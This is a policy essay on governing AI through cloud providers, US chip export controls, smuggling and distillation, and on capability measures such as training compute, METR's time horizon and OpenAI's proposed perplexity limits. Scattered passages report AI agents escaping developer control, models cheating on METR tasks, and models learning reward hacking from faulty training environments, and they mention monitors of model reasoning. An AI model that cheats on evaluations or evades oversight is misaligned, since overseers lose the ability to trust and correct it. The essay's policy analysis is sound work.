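Because so many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, a government could regulate developers through those companies. Lennart Heim and colleagues worked out this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A cloud company could protect models from theft, keep records of its biggest customers, verify who they are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Only the last of these denies anyone access, but a regulator would need the records to know when to use it.

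A cloud company can easily tell how many chips each customer used and for how long, because it bills for them. This sets an upper limit on the size of any training run. The company has a harder time telling what the chips were doing without reading the customer's data. The pattern of use gives some indication, because training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the work of answering users' questions rises and falls with the time of day. To hide a large run, a customer could split the work among several providers, none of which would see the total.

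Cloud companies also have their own interests. Google supplies Anthropic with compute, owns part of it and competes with it. A company in that position has reason both to overlook a profitable customer's faults and to report a rival's. A report from Amazon, Anthropic's other main supplier, apparently led the government to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

American export rules now require some data centres to check whether a customer is Chinese or otherwise barred, but do not require them to ask whether the customer has tested its model.

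### American export rules since 2025

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much wider rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world, with easier terms for trusted countries, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

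The administration then bargained over chips as part of its trade policy. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed the decision in July. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume the sales to restart Chinese supplies of essential materials. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. That autumn the two countries reached a trade truce, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule against affiliates of blacklisted companies until November 2026.

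In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip, if the government got 25 per cent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the sales on a formal footing the next month. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now considers each application for the H200 and similar chips if the exporter meets certain conditions, which include these:

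- Sales to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped of the same chip to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay any American order.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's specifications before export.

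The last condition also helps the government collect its share. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and a 25 per cent import tariff now applies to them.

The laboratory must not have a financial interest in any party to the sale, and it chooses its own sample of chips from each batch. The US government has therefore defined independence more carefully for laboratories that test exported chips than for the auditors AI companies promised to hire under the White House accord.

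Critics think the January rule allows China too much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if China imported three million H200s in 2026, Chinese chipmakers would need until at least 2028 or 2029 to supply as much computing power themselves. The rule's volume limit probably prevents exports on that scale, because Nvidia would first have to ship six million H200s to American customers, and Epoch AI estimates that it sold 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds worldwide in 2025. But even one million H200s would exceed Huawei's expected output for 2026.

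### The rule on renting

For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent the same chip in another country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reported in May 2026 that there was still no cap on such renting, even for Nvidia's newest products. At the end of that month, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy advanced chips, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This clarified the rule on purchases but did not restrict renting.

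BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, covers rented computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" compute to a company headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future exports. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted, but exempts sales to American companies there if the seller reports them.

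"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A data centre can rent the equivalent of up to about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among linked buildings.

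### Who decides, and for what?

BIS issues the licences but may not be in charge. Its press release for the November rule, BIS (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over foreign sales of Nvidia's chips. BIS looks a little like the contractor on the TSR.2, since every decision formally passes through it while other offices decide the outcome.

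The government also made the rule quickly by issuing it as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect without the usual prior comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is already in force, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The aims have varied by decision. The government's share of Nvidia's sales raises revenue, and the reversal on the H20 served trade goals. The January rule protects American customers' place in the queue for chips. The November rule addresses security. BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation as things that foreign militaries and spies might pursue with advanced models. Some of these dangers worry people in AI safety too, but the rule deals with them by keeping compute from particular countries, and a reckless American developer can still buy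 as many chips as it can afford.

Congress could take some of these decisions away from the White House by writing limits into law. Until then, a president can use chips as leverage in negotiations, and may give up a control introduced for security in the next trade deal. Chinese buyers have to plan for sales being either allowed or blocked, which gives them a reason to develop alternatives even while sales are legal.

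### Smuggling

The figures below give the sizes of the bypasses in a single unit for comparison. The first follows from the November rule, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates or follow from them.

| | Computing power in H100s |
|---|---|
| Most that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence | about 760 |
| Huawei's site at Horinger | 81,000 |
| All the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 | 880,000 |
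| Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee | about 1.1 million |
| All the AI chips Nvidia will make in 2026 | 23 million |

Restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power have reached China, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. This conversion is rough, and newer chips would do more computing with the same power. If this estimate is about right, China has obtained more computing power in restricted Nvidia chips than Huawei will make in all of 2026.

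The usual statistics omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its *AI Chip Owners* explains that this figure excludes chips that entered China illegally. The figure therefore makes the controls look more effective than they have been.

The largest known case of suspected smuggling involves a company called Megaspeed. Johnson reports that it made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone on to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) adds that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore. If the suspicions prove correct, smugglers can move chips through ordinary-looking corporate purchases as well as in suitcases.

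Smugglers also deal in chip parts. According to Epoch AI, many of Huawei's 910C chips contain logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Some of the computing power of a chip counted as Chinese may therefore come from parts that evaded export controls earlier in the supply chain. Parts are harder to track than finished chips because they are smaller, cheaper and have more legitimate uses.

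### Renting abroad

Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. Cloud providers may track the figure, but they do not publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot enforce even its existing policies without a way to identify customers.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which gives a first idea of the scale. Some of those deals may have been in trouble anyway, and others may resume once a licence arrives. Still, the size of the total suggests that companies expect to have to follow the rule.

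A Chinese developer could evade the rule by renting 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But it could easily serve customers, since each question needs only a few chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to do something similar, training at home and running their finished models abroad.

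The exemption for recommendation systems is another loophole. Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep renting any amount of compute to choose what their users see. The same chips can train a language model, so the data centre's operator would have to know what its customer is using them for, which is the hardest of the checks that Heim and colleagues proposed.

### Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It will make about a quarter as many chips, and each is much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100.

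Memory is the immediate obstacle for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. By then Chinese memory should be more plentiful, and the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter more. The foundry that makes them cannot buy ASML's best machines, so control over the first step of the supply chain still limits Huawei several steps later.

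The effect is visible at Horinger, which is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about an eighth at the top of their range. They looked for bigger Chinese sites and found two that might match or slightly exceed it. The comparison covers single sites, so it is a poor guide to the capacity of a company that uses several, but large training runs are easier in one place.

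Chinese chips have become good enough for some purposes. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware and that its next model was late because of trouble with Huawei's chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Huawei designed one version of the 950 for processing the user's prompt, a stage that needs a lot of calculation but less of the scarce fast memory.

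Training a model is more demanding than running one. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If Chinese developers can do this regularly, American controls will limit how many large models they train and how fast, but will no longer prevent them from training one.

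### Efficient training

A developer can also use fewer chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, because Nvidia designed it to comply with the American rules then in force.

That figure shows how much the November rule still allows. On 760 chips, 2.8 million hours of chip time would take

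2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months.

A Chinese company willing to wait could therefore rent enough compute to repeat the V3 run without anyone needing a licence. V3 is two years old and well behind the best current models, and DeepSeek's figure leaves out the failed experiments before the final run. But methods keep improving, so 760 chips will be able to train a better model each year unless BIS lowers the limit.

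Better methods do less to close the gap between countries. American developers can read the same papers, and a developer with ten times the chips can use a more efficient method at ten times the scale. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues that Chinese models could match American ones while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. Total compute determines how many people and companies can use AI at once. A lead in it offers little protection against a danger that needs only one capable model, such as help with a biological weapon.

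### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This avoids some of the expensive trial and error by which the stronger model learned to answer well. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), the total would be about 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as many. The collected exchanges are too few to replace the basic training of a large model, but they may be far more useful per token than ordinary text, particularly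 for teaching a model to write software or reason through a problem.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The Next Web reported that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of "industrial-scale" distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their accounts, since the more distillation explains, the more Chinese progress looks like theft. The arithmetic above fits the second account better, because a company needs a strong model of its own before such a small set of answers can improve it much.

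Chip controls do not stop distillation. The American developers control this route through their user accounts and can close suspicious accounts. They cannot block distillation completely while they sell answers to the public, because a patient buyer can spread its questions over thousands of accounts that each look ordinary. Stricter checks would also inconvenience honest customers.

### Verification in chips

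Some proposals would put the check inside the chip. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. The chip can be no further away than

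distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in China. A slower response doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may have been busy. The method also fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and uses it to respond from another place.

Verifying the location of chips would help investigators detect smuggling, because a batch of chips that stopped responding would attract attention. It would do nothing about renting, since a chip in Malaysia can pass every location test while a Chinese company uses it over the internet.

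More ambitious schemes would record what a chip has been doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check that the record matches the snapshots. Two countries that did not trust each other might use this to verify a limit on training. It would require new features in the chips, inspectors whom both sides accept, and an accurate count of the chips in each country. Smuggling has already made such counts unreliable.

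Chip sellers worry that built-in controls will drive customers away. In the summer of 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia replied that its chips have no "kill switches" and should not have them. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20. Built-in controls give whoever holds them more power only over people who keep buying the chips, and a Chinese company that expects Washington to switch off its data centre will put up with slower Huawei chips. The same controls might cause less trouble in chips for American data centres, which have no equally good alternative to buy, but the debate so far has mainly been about exports.

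### Do safety organisations have a say?

Safety organisations' influence comes through research. None of them approves licences, chooses which countries need them or sits on a body that does. Epoch AI's estimates are among the few public figures on Chinese compute, and both supporters and opponents of tighter controls need such figures. Several of Sastry and Heim's collaborators came from policy institutes concerned with AI safety. The American controls began more than a year before either paper appeared, so the papers can at most have helped to shape what followed.

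A legislature could give outside evaluators some control over access to computing power by requiring developers to undergo a test before renting a large number of chips, though the United States has no such rule. A developer that skipped the test would lose its rented compute, which is a much greater threat than bad publicity. The rule would restrict OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, which owns its data centres, unless it also covered companies that use their own chips.

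Safety researchers need the owners of compute far more than the owners need them. METR relies on free use of developers' models. The Center for AI Safety has offered other researchers free use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips, which has about as much computing power as 80 H100s. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives academics computing time, much of it from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Britain's AI Security Institute funds research on alignment (making models behave as people intend), and its grants can include credits for Amazon's cloud.

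Public computers reduce this dependence but do not end it. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public computer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Scientists in every field share the machine, which has about 0.5% of Colossus 2's computing power. Researchers can use it to study the inner workings of a medium-sized open model or to test a new training method on a small one. To find out whether the method still works on a frontier model, they have to ask a company that can train one.

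## Who decides what all developers are measured by?

Legislatures choose the measures that legally bind developers, and so far they have mostly chosen training compute. METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, has no legal force but has become a common measure of progress. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing limits on AI capability on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied within two weeks that perplexity alone would be a poor basis.

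| Measure | Who calculates it? | Who can check it? | What if a developer gives no figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Regulators, from company records; chip suppliers, roughly | Fines, if the model is over the threshold |
| Time horizon | METR | Other researchers, in part | METR can test the model once it is on sale |
| Perplexity | The developer, on its own code | Only people the developer lets in | Nothing so far |

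### How a measure becomes unavoidable

Banks needed credit ratings because financial rules referred to them, and they still needed them after the ratings had become unreliable. Measures that no rule requires are easier to drop. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was for years a standard test of new models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93 per cent. Companies have now stopped reporting their MMLU scores, but they would still be reporting them if a law had required it.

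Whoever writes a law's definition of risk also decides which dangers count. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage falls well below the law's threshold, even if it shows that a developer has lost control of its agents.

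### Training compute

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can add models below the threshold to its list of models with systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament.

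American rules have used a threshold of 10²⁶, ten times as high. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers above it to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California now requires a developer above the threshold to publish a report on its model, and to have a safety framework if its revenue is also over $500 million a year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

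A developer can estimate the compute for a training run in advance:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the model's prediction takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU line? | Over the US line? |
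|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which saves a lot of compute. It was one of the strongest open models of its time, and its training used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

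The formula describes pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Both laws also count the operations used in this stage. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that the Californian total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total may have very different abilities.

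Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a small model can learn from a large one whose training somebody else paid for. The EU counts compute that a developer uses to generate training data, but California's definition does not mention it. Neither total includes inference, the computing a model does when it answers. A customer who lets a model work on a problem for hours, or runs a thousand copies of it, can get results that one would not predict from its training compute.

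Training methods also improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies train models above a fixed compute threshold. The thresholds can therefore cover more and more developers while missing some of the most capable models.

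This may already have happened in California. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that this count includes reinforcement learning. Another user on the same page thinks that Mythos and Fable probably exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models", and the law does not require reports on them. Anthropic publishes reports on its major models anyway. The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of the same models.

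California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature. Its recommendations must take account of other governments' thresholds and align with any definition in federal law, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Congress could therefore determine California's measure by writing its own definition, even in a law that isn't about California.

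Developers calculate their own totals. Cloud companies could use their bills to provide a rough check, but not for Google, which trains on its own chips. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence while empowering government bodies to verify what they say. A developer above the threshold risks a fine if it does not report. A developer below it avoids the duties described above, although Europe still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Totals just under the threshold are therefore the most important to check, but developers might never have to submit them.

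### METR's time horizon

METR measures what a finished model can do. It assembles tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people do them to find out how long each takes. Then it runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose that *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on a task that takes a person two hours, and a 33 per cent chance on one that takes 16. Its horizon is eight hours at 50 per cent success but only two hours at 80 per cent. Neither figure is the time for which the model itself can work, since it may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

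The measure caught on because hours are easier to understand than benchmark scores. METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 included METR's estimate of a little over two hours for that model. The International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, has used METR's trend as evidence of how fast agents are improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the 50 per cent horizon as one of its four measures of capability. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 imposes any duty based on a model's horizon.

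That may be fortunate, because the measure has become unreliable for the best models. METR can find the task length at which a model fails half the time only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. In February 2026, it first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. The estimate later fell to about 12 hours after METR corrected a modelling error. If a law had imposed duties at, say, 24 hours, regulators could not have used this measure to settle whether the model qualified. METR reported in June that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how the model's cheating was counted.

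Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. Timing five people on a month-long task would take METR five months of skilled work for one data point, and developers now release new models every few weeks.

*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy and its long ones tend to need specialist knowledge, so the scale mixes endurance with coding skill and expertise. A model's score could rise by hours because it learned more about machine learning, even if it got no better at long projects. METR has studied some of these problems itself, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions notes on the measure's limitations and research on how results vary with the software that lets a model use tools.

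Other researchers can examine METR's method and repeat some of its tests, but METR keeps many tasks private. Once a model is on sale, METR scores it even if the developer declines to cooperate, though it may have to do so without seeing the model's raw reasoning. The developer can prevent METR from scoring a model that it uses only internally.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November for perplexity as a metric developers could share. The essay treats a language model as a compressor, a program that predicts text well enough to store it in less space, and attributes most surprising new abilities to better compression.

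To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the probabilities for three tokens were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

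OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, and tests each model after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
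| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, put the idea to other companies on 30 November.

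Perplexity has an advantage over compute for this purpose. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a sixth of the chips, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. A company can also measure perplexity before the model has learned to act as an agent, when stopping is still fairly safe. But nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki admits not knowing what will happen between 0.68 and 0.70, so the first limit would be partly a guess.

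### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on a Japanese website, sets out Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models:

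| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scores only slightly better on it than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress made in those years.

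*Over eight months of progress in two* explains that Kaplan's scores come from an index that Anthropic calculates partly from internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. But the public version of the index shows a trend in the same direction. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by about 14 points a year among reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and by about 6 among other models.

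The second drawback is gaming. Companies normally want to look good on a benchmark, but a limit gives them a reason to look worse. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays Kaplan's point that a developer could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. For example, it might hold back some code until after the official measurement. Keeping the test questions secret, the usual safeguard against cheating, does not stop a developer from doing badly on purpose.

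Third, Kaplan expects companies that cannot improve pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for reward, and it says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a badly designed task may learn to cheat elsewhere.

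Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a cap would slow progress. It estimates that open reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of closed models, a year's progress would take almost two years under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly. Companies under a cap would move staff and chips into reinforcement learning, so the real delay could be shorter. Even a few extra months could still help people build better monitors.

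The two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had already mentioned "other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss but add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. I think Kaplan is right that loss should not be the only limit, but the proposed additions are harder to measure.

### Checking a private number

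Even an honest comparison of losses is difficult at present. Each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is more predictable than other code. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If the first divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 150, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. With a limit at 0.70, only the second would have to stop.

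Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve that problem. An outside evaluator could solve the other one by running every company's pretrained model on the same secret text, but companies rarely give the access this would need, since they do not usually sell a model in that state. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. Kaplan's reply does propose outside checks by independent testers and evaluators embedded in the companies, and suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter gaming.

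Anthropic had earlier suggested its own measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They include how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor these measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what readers might learn from such an arrangement. METR had deep access and could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

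Developers currently lose nothing by keeping their perplexity private. Mowshowitz has called on Google and other leading developers to publish theirs, but this puts only mild pressure on them. The White House accord could change that, since its six signatories plan to agree on shared standards, and Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help with that work. If the signatories adopted perplexity as a standard, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would have to produce the number too, and all six would have a say in how to calculate it.
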